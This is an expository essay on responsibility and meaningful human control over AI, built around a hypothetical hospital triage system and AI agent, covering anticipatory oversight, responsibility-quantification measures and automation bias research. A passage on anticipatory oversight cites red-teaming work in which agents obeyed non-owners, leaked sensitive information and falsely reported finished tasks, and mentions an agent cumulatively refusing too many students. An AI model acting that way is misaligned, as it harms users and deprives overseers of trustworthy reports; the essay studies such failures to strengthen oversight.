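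Responsibility usually follows control, but van de Poel and Sand argue that a person can also take responsibility first and then seek the control it requires. They describe a woman who is worried about traffic in her neighbourhood. She knows that speed bumps or traffic lights would help but has no power to install them, so nobody could fairly assign her responsibility for safe streets. When the council fails to act, she takes on that responsibility anyway and then tries to gain control, perhaps by organising her neighbours or standing for election to the council.

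One objection is that people cannot owe what they cannot bring about. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks rely on a similar principle about reasons when they argue that responsibility gaps are incoherent. If the principle also holds for obligations, the woman cannot owe her neighbours safe streets on the day she takes up the cause, because she cannot yet bring them about, and what she calls her responsibility is only an ambition.

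Van de Poel and Sand largely meet this objection by requiring that the woman reasonably believe she can find a workable process and gain enough control over it in the not too distant future. Similarly, an organist who agrees in January to play at a wedding in June can be obliged to perform a piece she can't play yet, because she can practise. If it becomes clear that no amount of practice will be enough, she is no longer obliged to perform it, but she is obliged to warn the couple while they can still find someone else. The objection therefore restricts when someone can be responsible for something they don't yet control, but it doesn't show that control must always come first.

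Van de Poel and Sand compare taking on such a responsibility to making a promise. It is usually praiseworthy rather than required, and it can be a mistake if it interferes with existing obligations. Others can't simply impose it. A diplomat whose government tells her to solve the conflict in the Middle East has a political task, but it becomes her moral responsibility only if she accepts it. However, they think people may be obliged to take on a responsibility if the problem is serious and urgent, if they have or could acquire a special ability to help, or if they have a close connection to the problem, such as authority over the area. All three considerations apply to a hospital and its own emergency department.

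The woman's streets were dangerous before she did anything, and if she fails, they will probably be no worse. But a hospital that switches on a system hoping to learn to control it later creates a danger for the patients who arrive in the meantime. Van de Poel and Sand raise a similar worry about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which could extend human control but might also introduce new risks that nobody can control. The hospital may therefore accept responsibility for the system before it has control, for instance when it signs the contract, but it needs the control before any patient depends on the system. The hospital can always meet this requirement, because it can leave the system off.

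### Giving up control to get better results

People often introduce a technology to gain better control over a task and then fear that it will take control away from them. Di Nucci's *The Control Paradox* gives this tension its name. In a passage that van de Poel and Sand quote, he writes, "In order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it." He argues that software controls cars and many other things better than people do, so anyone who really cares about control should leave these things to software.

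Part of the paradox disappears once we distinguish control over the steps from control over the result. The hospital's doctors give up control over each patient's place in the queue so that fewer dangerous cases go unrecognised. People make the same exchange, without contradiction, whenever they hire a specialist.

But a system can improve results while leaving people with less control over them. Suppose the system cuts misses from 100 to 50, and then a new infection with harmless-looking early symptoms reaches the district. When doctors ranked the patients, the head of the department could warn them in the morning, and they would be looking for the infection by the afternoon. If the provider needs six weeks to retrain the system, the hospital gets better results in ordinary weeks but has less control when the new infection arrives. Di Nucci's reasoning shows that software can control some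 things better than people can. People gain control from this only if they can still redirect the software, for example by adding a rule of their own that same afternoon.

### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. By November 2015, nine states had called for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, and many more agreed that people should keep control over the use of force. But policy-makers and engineers had no detailed account of what meaningful human control was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one by extending guidance control to actions that people carry out through machines.

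They point out that a person can be "in the loop" without having control, for example if their job is to press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Even someone who makes a real difference to the outcome may lack control if the circumstances keep them from responding properly or if they don't understand what the system can do. A nurse who has to click "confirm" before each ranking takes effect could have all three problems.

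Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- *Tracking:* the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- *Tracing:* it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. This person must understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

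As Baum and colleagues explain, a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behaviour. The hospital can test this to some extent. If the system ranked a patient as urgent because of chest pain, and the hospital deletes the chest pain from the record, the patient should move down the queue. If the hospital changes only the patient's postcode, the ranking should normally stay the same.

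Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) discusses cars that a person and an automated system take turns driving. The manufacturer may know the limits of the system and of its drivers but use the terms and conditions to shift all responsibility to the driver. The driver knows she is responsible but badly overestimates the car, or her own ability to take over in time. The hospital would have the same problem if the provider knew the system was unreliable for elderly patients, but the nurses didn't know this and had to sign a form accepting responsibility for every ranking.

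Telling the nurses about the weakness would solve only part of this problem. Khomkhunsorn warns that relying heavily on AI can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets people stop seeing the results as their own. A nurse could fully understand the software and still not feel responsible for its rankings.

### Whose reasons, and which ones

The tracking condition leaves open which reasons a system should respond to. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons by how closely they bear on the system's behaviour. Proximal reasons concern what to do now, such as braking for a pedestrian. Distal reasons are plans, values and norms that cover many actions, such as a driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A car that brakes and changes lanes correctly can still drive faster than that plan calls for.

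At the hospital, a patient's low blood pressure is a proximal reason to see him at once, while a policy that nobody should wait longer because they speak little English is a distal reason. The system could respond correctly to every symptom in its records and still violate the policy, because receptionists record fewer symptoms for patients they can't understand.

Distal reasons also give people far from the decision some control over it. If a car responds to road signs and traffic rules, it responds to the intentions of the people who made them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that a machine can become more autonomous while human control over it increases. But they don't think following someone's general plans is enough for control. They criticise an older account by the traffic psychologist John Michon because it could imply that people holding "very loose reins" control a car even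 if they don't understand how it carries out their plans.

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Veluwenkamp argues that for a system to be under meaningful human control, it must track normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count for or against an action, rather than whatever motivates its owners. Otherwise, a triage system would meet the condition even if it ranked poor patients low because its managers wanted it to.

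His argument leads to a difficulty, because many consequentialist theories hold that the danger to a patient gives everyone the same reason to help. If so, finding that the system tracks this reason does not show whose reason it is or who is responsible for the system. Baum and colleagues reply that reasons enter the system through somebody's role. Anyone may have a reason to protect the patient, but it is the head of the department's job to build that protection into the triage rules. They accept that this answer works only where somebody has such a role. The hospital therefore has to assign responsibility for the system first, because it can't discover who is responsible by studying the software's behaviour.

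### Four ways to close a control gap

A system has a control gap when it has too little control for the risks it creates. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close the gap. Two increase control, either by making the artificial agent a moral agent or by giving people meaningful control over it. The other two, safety engineering and limits on where and how the system operates, reduce how much control the system needs.

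Nobody knows how to turn triage software into a moral agent, and doing so might not be safe. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks wonder whether a machine with full moral agency could also have a weak will or a bad one.

Human control is more realistic but takes up staff time. Suppose, again for illustration, that the system sends 40,000 of the 50,000 patients to the waiting room each year, and that a nurse looks at each of them and can move anyone forward. That is about 110 patients a day, so spending two minutes on each would take more than three and a half hours of nursing time a day. If the system misses 50 dangerous cases a year, the nurses would see about one a week, or one in every 800 patients they check. It is hard to stay alert for something so rare, and only experiments can show how often people in this position succeed.

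The nurses' observations also have to reach someone who can act on them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that information can get lost within an organisation when its members' roles are badly aligned. If a night nurse reports a strange ranking to a supervisor who has no power over the system, the hospital may keep using the system as before.

Safety engineers surround the system with barriers. Proactive barriers prevent accidents. For example, sensors at the entrance to a dangerous part of a building site can check that everyone is wearing a helmet. Reactive barriers limit the damage, as a backup generator does during a power cut. The hospital could add a proactive barrier by sending every patient with very low blood pressure straight to a doctor, whatever the system's ranking. As a reactive barrier, it could repeat the measurements of everyone in the waiting room every half hour.

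The main drawback of such barriers is false alarms. Suppose the blood-pressure rule sends an extra 2,000 patients a year to the front of the queue, of whom 20 have a dangerous condition that the system missed. Misses fall from 50 to 30, but the other 1,980 patients, more than five a day, also go ahead of people who may need a doctor sooner. The rule also relies on the same measurements as the system, so if someone types in the wrong blood pressure, both may fail.

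Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the fourth method social control. It includes laws and voluntary rules, such as a requirement that drones keep away from built-up areas. Such a limit can be very dependable because nobody has to notice a mistake while the system is running. The hospital could use the system only for patients under 80, or only when enough nurses are on duty.

Limiting the system's use means that some patients lose its benefit. Turning it off at night because there are fewer staff to supervise it would remove it when tired doctors most need help. If half of the doctors' 100 misses a year happen at night, and so do half of the system's 50, using the system only by day would result in 75 misses a year instead of 50. Letting doctors rank the patients over 80 is different, because doctors rank those patients better than the system does. The hospital should therefore judge each limit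 by what will happen to the patients it excludes.

It could also let the system move patients forward in the queue but never back. A dangerous case that the system missed would then keep the place a doctor gave it, although it might wait longer behind patients the system moved forward. This is a safe way to begin, but it saves no work, because doctors would still have to rank all 50,000 patients.

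### Overseeing an AI agent in advance

These methods are easiest to apply to a system that makes one decision at a time, and work less well for an AI agent that takes many small actions. If the research leader whom Baum and colleagues describe approved every message from her agent, she would lose the benefit of having it, but a general review of its results could be too coarse to prevent harm. For example, each refusal to meet a student can be justified, yet over a week the agent can turn down far more students than she would have agreed to.

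Baum and colleagues therefore propose anticipatory oversight, in which most of the supervision takes place before and after the agent acts. They draw on Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans a task, teaches the machine to do it, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. As machines become more autonomous, monitoring becomes less feasible, so supervisors have to rely more on planning, teaching and learning. Managers delegate to people in much the same way, but they can ask an employee whether he sees why a rule matters. The supervisor of an AI agent has to write down much that a colleague would already know.

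They call the result a normative agenda, and it has four kinds of content. Suppose the hospital uses an AI agent to run its waiting room and puts one senior doctor in charge of it. Her agenda might include:

- *Purposes:* notice when patients are getting worse, and keep waiting times short where this is compatible with safety.
- *Limits on authority:* the agent may order blood tests and repeat measurements, but it may not send anyone home.
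- *Considerations for cases the rules do not settle:* a quiet patient is not necessarily well, and people with dementia may not report pain.
- *Escalation conditions:* the agent must call a doctor if two measurements in a row get worse, if it cannot interpret a patient's symptoms, or if more than 40 people are waiting.

The escalation conditions trigger direct human intervention at points the doctor chose in advance. Baum and colleagues see the two kinds of oversight as complementary.

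The agenda also has to affect what the agent does. Developers can train the agent to follow it or build restrictions into how the agent makes decisions. The hospital can add outside barriers, such as denying the agent access to the software that discharges patients. These barriers work even if the training has failed.

Every Friday, the doctor inspects what the agent has done. She notices that patients who do not answer when the agent calls them lose their place in the queue. Each decision looked reasonable on its own, but many of these patients were deaf or confused. She adds a rule that a nurse must look for them, and the following Friday she checks that the agent has followed it. Baum and colleagues expect inspection to work like this, by revealing commitments the supervisor had but never thought to write down.

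They set three requirements for the technology. The agenda must be expressible as reasons with exceptions, because a flat list of prohibitions will not fit every case. The supervisor must be able to read the agent's records and see patterns in them, so a million separate justifications would be useless to her. Her revisions must take effect quickly and reliably, or the next inspection will cover actions the agent took under the old rules.

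### Whether this discharges the duty

Baum and colleagues argue that someone who properly oversees an agent in this way is thereby fulfilling their prospective responsibility. The argument has three premises:

1. Prospective responsibility is the obligation, attached to a person's role, to guard against the harms that their activities impose on others.
2. Anticipatory oversight has the same basis, because the agenda sets out what the person's role requires them to protect.
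3. When the activity is using an AI agent, guarding against those harms consists in setting and maintaining the agenda.

The third premise is the most doubtful. The senior doctor could write an excellent agenda and inspect the records every week while the agent's calls for help went to a phone that nobody answered at night. Baum and colleagues could reply that arranging night cover is the managers' duty, since their claim covers only what her own role requires. They could also reply that she had not properly overseen an agent whose calls reached nobody. But if every missing precaution counts as missing oversight, the premise becomes true by definition and gives her little guidance.

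It is easier to defend the more modest claim that setting limits, inspecting results and revising the limits are close to Goodin's three requirements for seeing to it that something happens. Goodin also requires people to satisfy themselves that the process works, so the doctor needs evidence that the agent follows her agenda.

Baum and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which Shapira and colleagues tried to make working AI agents fail and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. False reports especially undermine anticipatory oversight, because the supervisor may be checking a record the agent wrote. The hospital would need independent records, such as readings directly from the blood-pressure monitors.

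This is why Baum and colleagues would postpone the use of high-risk agents that nobody can properly oversee, instead of lowering the standard for oversight. They leave open whether using such an agent would also break the EU's AI Act, because the oversight the Act requires depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

Postponing use of the agent can harm patients whose deterioration it would have noticed when nobody else was watching them. But a hospital that can't tell what the agent is doing has little basis for claiming that it would help these patients. The hospital may also be able to reduce the agent's authority until somebody can oversee it. An agent that only suggests which patients a nurse should measure again needs much less oversight than one that orders tests and rearranges the queue.

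### Moral luck and the illusion of control

One objection concerns moral luck, which arises when our moral judgement of people depends on things they could not control. Suppose senior doctors at two hospitals write the same agenda with the same care, and neither thinks of patients who go outside to smoke. Such a patient collapses in the car park at one hospital, but this never happens at the other. People will probably judge the doctor at the first hospital more harshly, although she did nothing different.

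Baum and colleagues accept that anticipatory oversight redistributes moral luck without removing it. The supervisor relies less on the agent happening to act well in a particular case and more on having happened to anticipate the cases that arise. They deny that this turns bad luck into fault. The first doctor owes the family an answer even if she is not at fault, but she has an excuse if she could not reasonably have been expected to think of smokers.

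This is the right standard, but an inquiry may struggle to apply it, because the omission will look obvious once a patient has died. Dated copies of the agenda, with the doctor's reasons for each rule, would help the inquiry judge her by what she could have known. They would also make it harder for a careless supervisor to claim that nobody had warned her.

Another objection is that anticipatory oversight may create an illusion of control. A hospital can produce agendas and inspection records even if nobody is supervising the agent. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre", and they claim only that their requirements make it easier to detect. They also recognise that the work is demanding and that an organisation must give supervisors time for it. A doctor who has to inspect a week of records between two patients will probably sign them without checking them.

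The hospital can test its control by changing one of the limits in a copy of the system and checking whether the agent behaves differently. It could also add a few invented patients, whom the agent has clearly treated wrongly, to the records the doctor inspects on a Friday. If the agent behaves the same or the doctor approves the invented cases, the hospital has less control than its paperwork suggests.

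## Measuring how much control human supervisors have

A nurse who checks a triage system's rankings may be saving lives, or the results might be the same without her. To find out, the hospital needs to know what the system would have done on its own, which her job description and the number of rankings she confirms don't show. It can store each ranking before she sees it, compare the stored rankings with the final decisions to see how often she overrides the system, and follow up the patients to see whether her changes helped.

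### The uncertainty that the machine leaves

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) expresses a supervisor's influence as a single number. This number, called causal responsibility, is the human's unique share in determining the outcome, which is separate from blame. It comes from information theory, where entropy measures how uncertain a result is. Entropy is one bit when two outcomes are equally likely and zero when one outcome is certain.

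Let Z be the final decision and Y everything the machine contributes, including its data, its analysis and its recommendation. Then:

human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the decision, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the machine's contribution. The share is 0 if the machine's contribution fully determines the decision, and 1 if the decision is independent of it.

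Suppose a machine recommends each of two options half the time, and its supervisor departs from the recommendation at random in 5% of cases. The final decisions still divide equally, so H(Z) is one bit. Someone who knows the recommendation has a 5% chance of predicting the decision wrongly, which gives:

H(Z | Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

The supervisor's share is therefore about 29%. If she overrides the machine in only 1% of cases, her share is about 8%. The share is much larger than the percentage of decisions she changes because even rare overrides make the outcome much harder to predict. Giving the hospital's board the 29% figure without explaining this would mislead them.

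Douer and Meyer designed the measure for expected future use, so that engineers could compare systems before building them. They demonstrate it on an autonomous weapon that identifies targets while a human makes the final decision on each attack. The most important factor is how well the human and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. They measure this sensitivity as the distance between the average target and the average non-target, in standard deviations. They assume that the human is rational, knows how accurate the machine is, has independent information and weighs the possible errors as the machine's designers do.

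Under these assumptions, the human's share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. The share is between 40% and 60% if both are equally good, and between 60% and 80% if both are equally poor, because the machine's advice is then of little use. A low share is therefore not a sign of laziness, since a sensible person with a much better machine will nearly always follow it, even if the rules let her make the final decision.

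The human's share can increase when the human and the designers disagree about which errors are worse. Even with a machine three times as sensitive, a large disagreement can raise that share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. For example, if the provider had set the triage system to avoid false alarms, nurses who cared more about missed cases would be right to overrule it often.

The model assigns the same share of responsibility to a human who must approve each attack and to one who can only stop it, because both have the same information. This is doubtful in practice because the model ignores time. A nurse who has ten seconds to stop a ranking from taking effect has less control than one who must approve it first. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the measure to an operator's work, but only with simple automation, and describes the result as a proof of concept.

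### A large share can be useless

The measure counts a supervisor's influence whether it makes decisions better or worse. Suppose the machine in the example is right 95% of the time and errs equally often in each direction. A supervisor who overrules it at random in 5% of cases lowers the accuracy to 90.5%, while one who overrules it exactly when it is wrong raises the accuracy to 100%. Both have a share of 29%. A supervisor who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a share of 100%.

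The problem is worse in triage because dangerous cases are rare. Suppose, as before, that the hypothetical system sends 40,000 of the 50,000 patients to the waiting room, including 50 with a dangerous condition. An excellent nurse finds 30 of the 50 and moves only them forward, so her share is about 1%. A careless nurse moves 2,000 patients forward at random and finds two or three of the 50, but her share is about 29%, so a manager who rewarded nurses for a high share would favor her over the excellent nurse.

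A low share doesn't prove a lack of control either. A supervisor who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would have a share of zero, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict her decision. More realistically, the research leader who writes her AI agent's rules in advance may have no share in any individual message, because the measure counts only what people add while a system runs and includes her rules in the machine's contribution.

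Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, measure harmful influence as the probability of a wrong decision under one arrangement minus the probability under an alternative. They count negative results as zero. Their main comparison is between a person deciding every case and an AI model that decides when it is confident and passes the other cases to a person.

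This comes closer to what patients care about, but Qi and colleagues then reduce the figure if the arrangement saves money or time. That may be reasonable for judging whether the arrangement was worthwhile overall, but it is an odd way to measure blame, because a hospital that accepted more missed cases would look less blameworthy the more it saved. Reporting the additional errors and the savings separately would be clearer.

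### Judging a single event

The entropy measure can't be used to assess a single decision, such as one a family asks about after a patient dies, because it requires the probabilities of different outcomes and a single event shows only one outcome. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) keeps the entropy measure for past work in which a person used the same system many times, and proposes two other measures for a single event.

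One measure is the person's share in forming the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of the probability of danger, based on the machine's information alone, the person's own information alone, and both combined. The closer the combined estimate is to the person's own, the larger her share. The other measure is how reasonable her action was, given what she knew. It divides the exponential of her action's expected value by the exponential of the best available action's expected value, so the best action scores 1.

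In their example, one case in five is a real signal. A machine raises an alarm, which on its own makes a signal 72% likely. The person has seen something that on its own makes a signal 1% likely. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. On a scale designed for comparing probabilities, this combined estimate is 0.58 away from the machine's and 0.16 away from the person's, so her share is 0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 0.16), or about 79%. She dismisses the alarm, which turns out to be right. But dismissing it had an expected value of 7.6, against −8.4 for acting on it, so her decision scores 1, meaning it was fully reasonable even though it led to a loss.

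An inquiry could learn from this example because it keeps the bad outcome out of the judgement. The exact scores are less trustworthy, partly because they depend on the choice of units. Expressing the same values in units ten times as large would raise the score for acting on the alarm from almost zero to about 0.2, even though the situation would be the same. The scores also depend on someone's estimate of how strongly a nurse's impression of a patient counted as evidence against danger, and that estimate will probably have to be made after the patient has died.

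Qi and colleagues also assign responsibility for individual errors. If the machine wrongly decided a case that a person would have got right, they hold the machine and whoever designed the rule for passing cases to a person responsible. If the machine passed the case on and the person made a mistake she would have made anyway, they hold the person responsible. Holding the person responsible is too harsh if they mean blame, because they describe such mistakes as beyond the abilities of both the human and the machine, and inability is normally an excuse.

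### What people do in the laboratory

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether their formula for ideal supervisors also describes real ones, using 60 students in a simulated factory. In each trial, a student saw a rectangle representing an item and decided whether it was defective; defective items tended to be longer. A red or green square showed an automated system's conclusion. Students lost more points for accepting a defective item than for rejecting a good one, and they learned after each decision whether it was correct.

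Half the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one. Every student worked with two systems, one that was right 87% of the time and one that was right 69% of the time. Douer and Meyer analysed the last 50 of the 100 trials with each system, when the students had had time to learn.

| Student's own ability | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
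| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly good except when weak students used an accurate system. These students should almost always have followed it, but they overestimated their own ability and interfered. They did worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and copied the coloured square.

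In a second experiment, 30 more students with the hard task repeated this combination, and their measured share was 43%. They also used an equally sensitive system set to raise far more false alarms. The model predicted that they would rely on this system much less and have a share of 73%, and their measured share rose to 85%. Across all six conditions, predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. This figure overstates how accurate the predictions were, because a correlation can be high even when one prediction is 12% and the result is 46%.

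The students also rated how much they had contributed. Their ratings increased with their measured share, so people seem to have a fair idea of when they are not needed. But the ratings depended more on how good the system seemed than on what the students had contributed. Most of the students were engineering undergraduates, and they received immediate feedback. A triage nurse rarely hears what happened to the patients she sent home, so her sense of her influence may be much less accurate.

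### Following wrong advice

The weak students trusted the machine too little. The opposite mistake is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. This is the more obvious danger for someone whose job is to catch errors.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly only 20% of the time, and the most experienced 45%.

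Training in the use of AI may not be enough to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. All of them diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. In one group, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group with unaltered recommendations. The trial was small and used written cases. Errors are also much rarer in a good triage system than they were in this trial, which probably makes them harder to catch.

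The evidence from public administration is less uniform. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert, even when other evidence contradicted it. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person it concerned. The civil servants did not, perhaps because a recent scandal over discriminatory decisions about childcare benefits had made them more alert to the problem.

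These findings are compatible with the medical ones, because people may follow bad advice from a machine and be just as ready to follow it from a colleague. The finding about stereotypes matters for the hospital because the total number of rankings nurses overrule could seem adequate even if they correct the system's mistakes for some kinds of patient and accept them for others.

### Combinations of humans and AI

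*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the most comprehensive evidence. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. The paper reports the results in Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations.

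Humans and AI together did better than humans alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Both findings are averages over very different experiments, and the second depended heavily on whether the humans or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when humans were better than the AI, but adding a human made the results worse by 0.54 when the AI was better.

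Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, supervision works worst where the machine most outperforms people, which is where a hospital would have the strongest reason to install one.

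Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or the AI's confidence level, made no significant difference on average. This is discouraging for plans that rely on doctors studying a system's explanations, as most of the remedies in the diabetes project did.

The experiments mostly measured accuracy on artificial tasks. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to humans and AI in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to rely on. The combinations were also compared with the better of two imperfectly measured scores, which makes it slightly harder for any combination to score higher.

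MASAI, a large Swedish trial, has since tested a division of work fixed in advance. Software assessed the mammograms of more than 50,000 women and sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. A similar number of women had their mammograms read by the usual two radiologists without AI. In the final results (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The trial was designed to show that the new method was no worse, and it did so with 44% fewer readings. The software didn't decide alone in either group, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added.

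AI agents, which take many small actions, are even harder to supervise while they work. Baum and colleagues think monitoring is the part of any supervisor's job that is hardest to keep doing well, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies.

### When intervention raises total harm

Suppose nurses may overrule the triage system in either direction. The system alone misses 50 of the 1,000 dangerous cases. The nurses find 20 of these, but they also send back 35 patients whom the system had correctly ranked as urgent. Although the nurses tried to help, and did help those 20 patients, 65 dangerous cases now go unrecognised, 15 more than with the system alone.

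The hospital could easily overlook this harm, because 65 missed cases is well below the 100 that doctors alone used to miss, and the measure from Qi and colleagues would give zero additional harm. The harm appears only when the hospital compares this result with the system running alone. To make that comparison, it has to store the original rankings and follow up the patients whom nurses moved back as well as those they moved forward.

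A hospital that finds such a result can still keep the nurses involved. It could let them move patients forward on their own but require a doctor's agreement to move anyone back. If the doctors prevented all 35 mistakes, misses would fall to 30, but the urgent queue would be longer. Or the hospital could let nurses overrule the system only when they have information it lacks, such as a patient's colour or smell.

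Sometimes no such arrangement will work, and the hospital has to choose between human control and fewer missed cases. Douer and Meyer think designers and regulators should make this choice case by case. They warn against a compromise in which a person stays in the loop to satisfy a rule and adds nothing.

Keeping humans in control can be worthwhile even if it makes decisions somewhat less accurate. Past results may not apply to a new infection, and staff who never rank patients may not remember how when the system fails. People may also have a claim to a human decision. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives them a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It seems reasonable to want a prison sentence decided by a judge who can listen and be persuaded, even if software would predict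 reoffending slightly better.

These reasons are weaker in triage. A patient with a dangerous condition mainly wants to see a doctor in time, and it would be hard to justify 15 additional missed cases a year to the patients' families in order to give humans the final say. The hospital can meet most of the other concerns without letting nurses overrule every ranking, by holding regular practice sessions without the system, giving somebody the power to add a rule when an infection appears, and letting patients ask a doctor to reconsider. The case for individual control is stronger while there is little evidence that the system is better, because the 15 additional misses may then be an artefact of a small trial.

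### Signs that supervision is only nominal

A low rate of overruling isn't enough to show that supervision is empty. With 50 missed cases among 40,000 patients, even an excellent nurse who finds 30 of them makes a useful correction only about once in 1,300 patients, so a week without one is unremarkable. Over 4,000 patients, or about five weeks' worth, such a nurse would have a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous case. If a nurse has checked that many and moved nobody forward, the hospital should find out why. Other signs are more direct:

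- The supervisor sees only what the system shows her. Without information of her own, she has no basis for disagreeing.
- Her corrections have no connection with the system's errors. She overrules it as often when it is right as when it is wrong.
- She changes her mind to match the system. On some shifts, the hospital can ask her to write down her own ranking before she sees the system's, and then check how often she abandons a correct one.
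- Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing requires a form, a phone call and an explanation to her manager.
- She confirms rankings faster than anyone could read the patient's record.
- Decisions stay the same when she is away and the system's rankings take effect automatically.

None of these signs shows that the supervisor is at fault. Douer and Meyer worry that people with little real influence will become moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they could hardly have prevented. A hospital that finds several of these signs should therefore stop counting the nurse's confirmation as a safeguard in its safety case, and should not blame her for confirming a ranking that turns out to be wrong.

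## Deciding how far to trust the system

Nurses cannot examine every patient the triage system sends to the waiting room, and those patients have no way to check the system. If the staff rely on it too little, doctors will ignore rankings that could have saved someone, but with too much reliance nobody will notice bad rankings. How much they should rely on it depends mostly on evidence, but there is also the question of whether anyone can trust software the way a patient trusts a doctor.

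### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), described trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". To trust someone is to leave them able to harm you while feeling confident that they won't. We can rely on people without trusting them. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and they might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. A shopper worried about poisoned food may still rely on the shopkeeper to guard against it for the sake of profit, but she trusts him only if she also counts on him not to want his customers harmed.

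Baier then expands this into a three-part relation, in which A trusts B with something A values and B has some discretion in looking after it. The patient trusts the hospital with his life, and the hospital decides how soon he sees a doctor. This discretion has limits. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well, because nobody entrusted him with decorating it. A hospital that let its AI supplier build a commercial product from patients' records without asking the patients would similarly exceed its discretion.

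Baier's account can cover a patient who arrives in too much pain to think about whom he is trusting. Although "accepted" may suggest that the patient had a choice, Baier denied in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997) that trust has to begin with a voluntary act, or that the truster must think of possible betrayals.

The account is harder to extend to software. In her lectures *Trust* (1991), Baier argues that trustworthiness is more than the mechanical dependability of a well-programmed robot. Trusting someone means letting them judge what is good for us and waiting a while before asking them to explain themselves. Hospitals want triage software to do what it did in the tests, not to have that kind of freedom.

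### Whether software can be trustworthy

The philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He was responding to an expert group set up by the European Commission, which had called for trustworthy AI and applied the word to the technology as well as to the people behind it. Ryan lists five components of trust:

1. A has confidence that B will do something.
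2. A believes that B is competent to do it.
3. A is vulnerable to what B does.
4. B could betray A, and not merely disappoint A.
5. A expects B to act out of good will or a commitment to A.

AI can satisfy the first three. Some philosophers think these are enough for trust, because they regard it as a rational prediction of what someone will do. Ryan replies that this is only reliance. He uses the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal penalties. They can predict his behaviour and plan around it, but if they know his motive, they do not trust him.

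Ryan thinks AI fails the last two because it has no feelings towards anyone and cannot bear moral responsibility. He discusses an imaginary self-driving car whose robot chauffeur will not go through a red light, although a passenger urgently needs to reach a hospital. Her husband may feel let down, but the robot has not betrayed him, because its programming did not allow it to do otherwise.

Ryan also fears that calling AI trustworthy will divert responsibility from the companies that make it. The word's meaning doesn't imply this, since people can call a ladder trustworthy and still sue its manufacturer when it breaks. Whether such language helps companies in practice is an empirical question. Lima and colleagues found that people blame software about as much as humans, which gives Ryan's worry some support.

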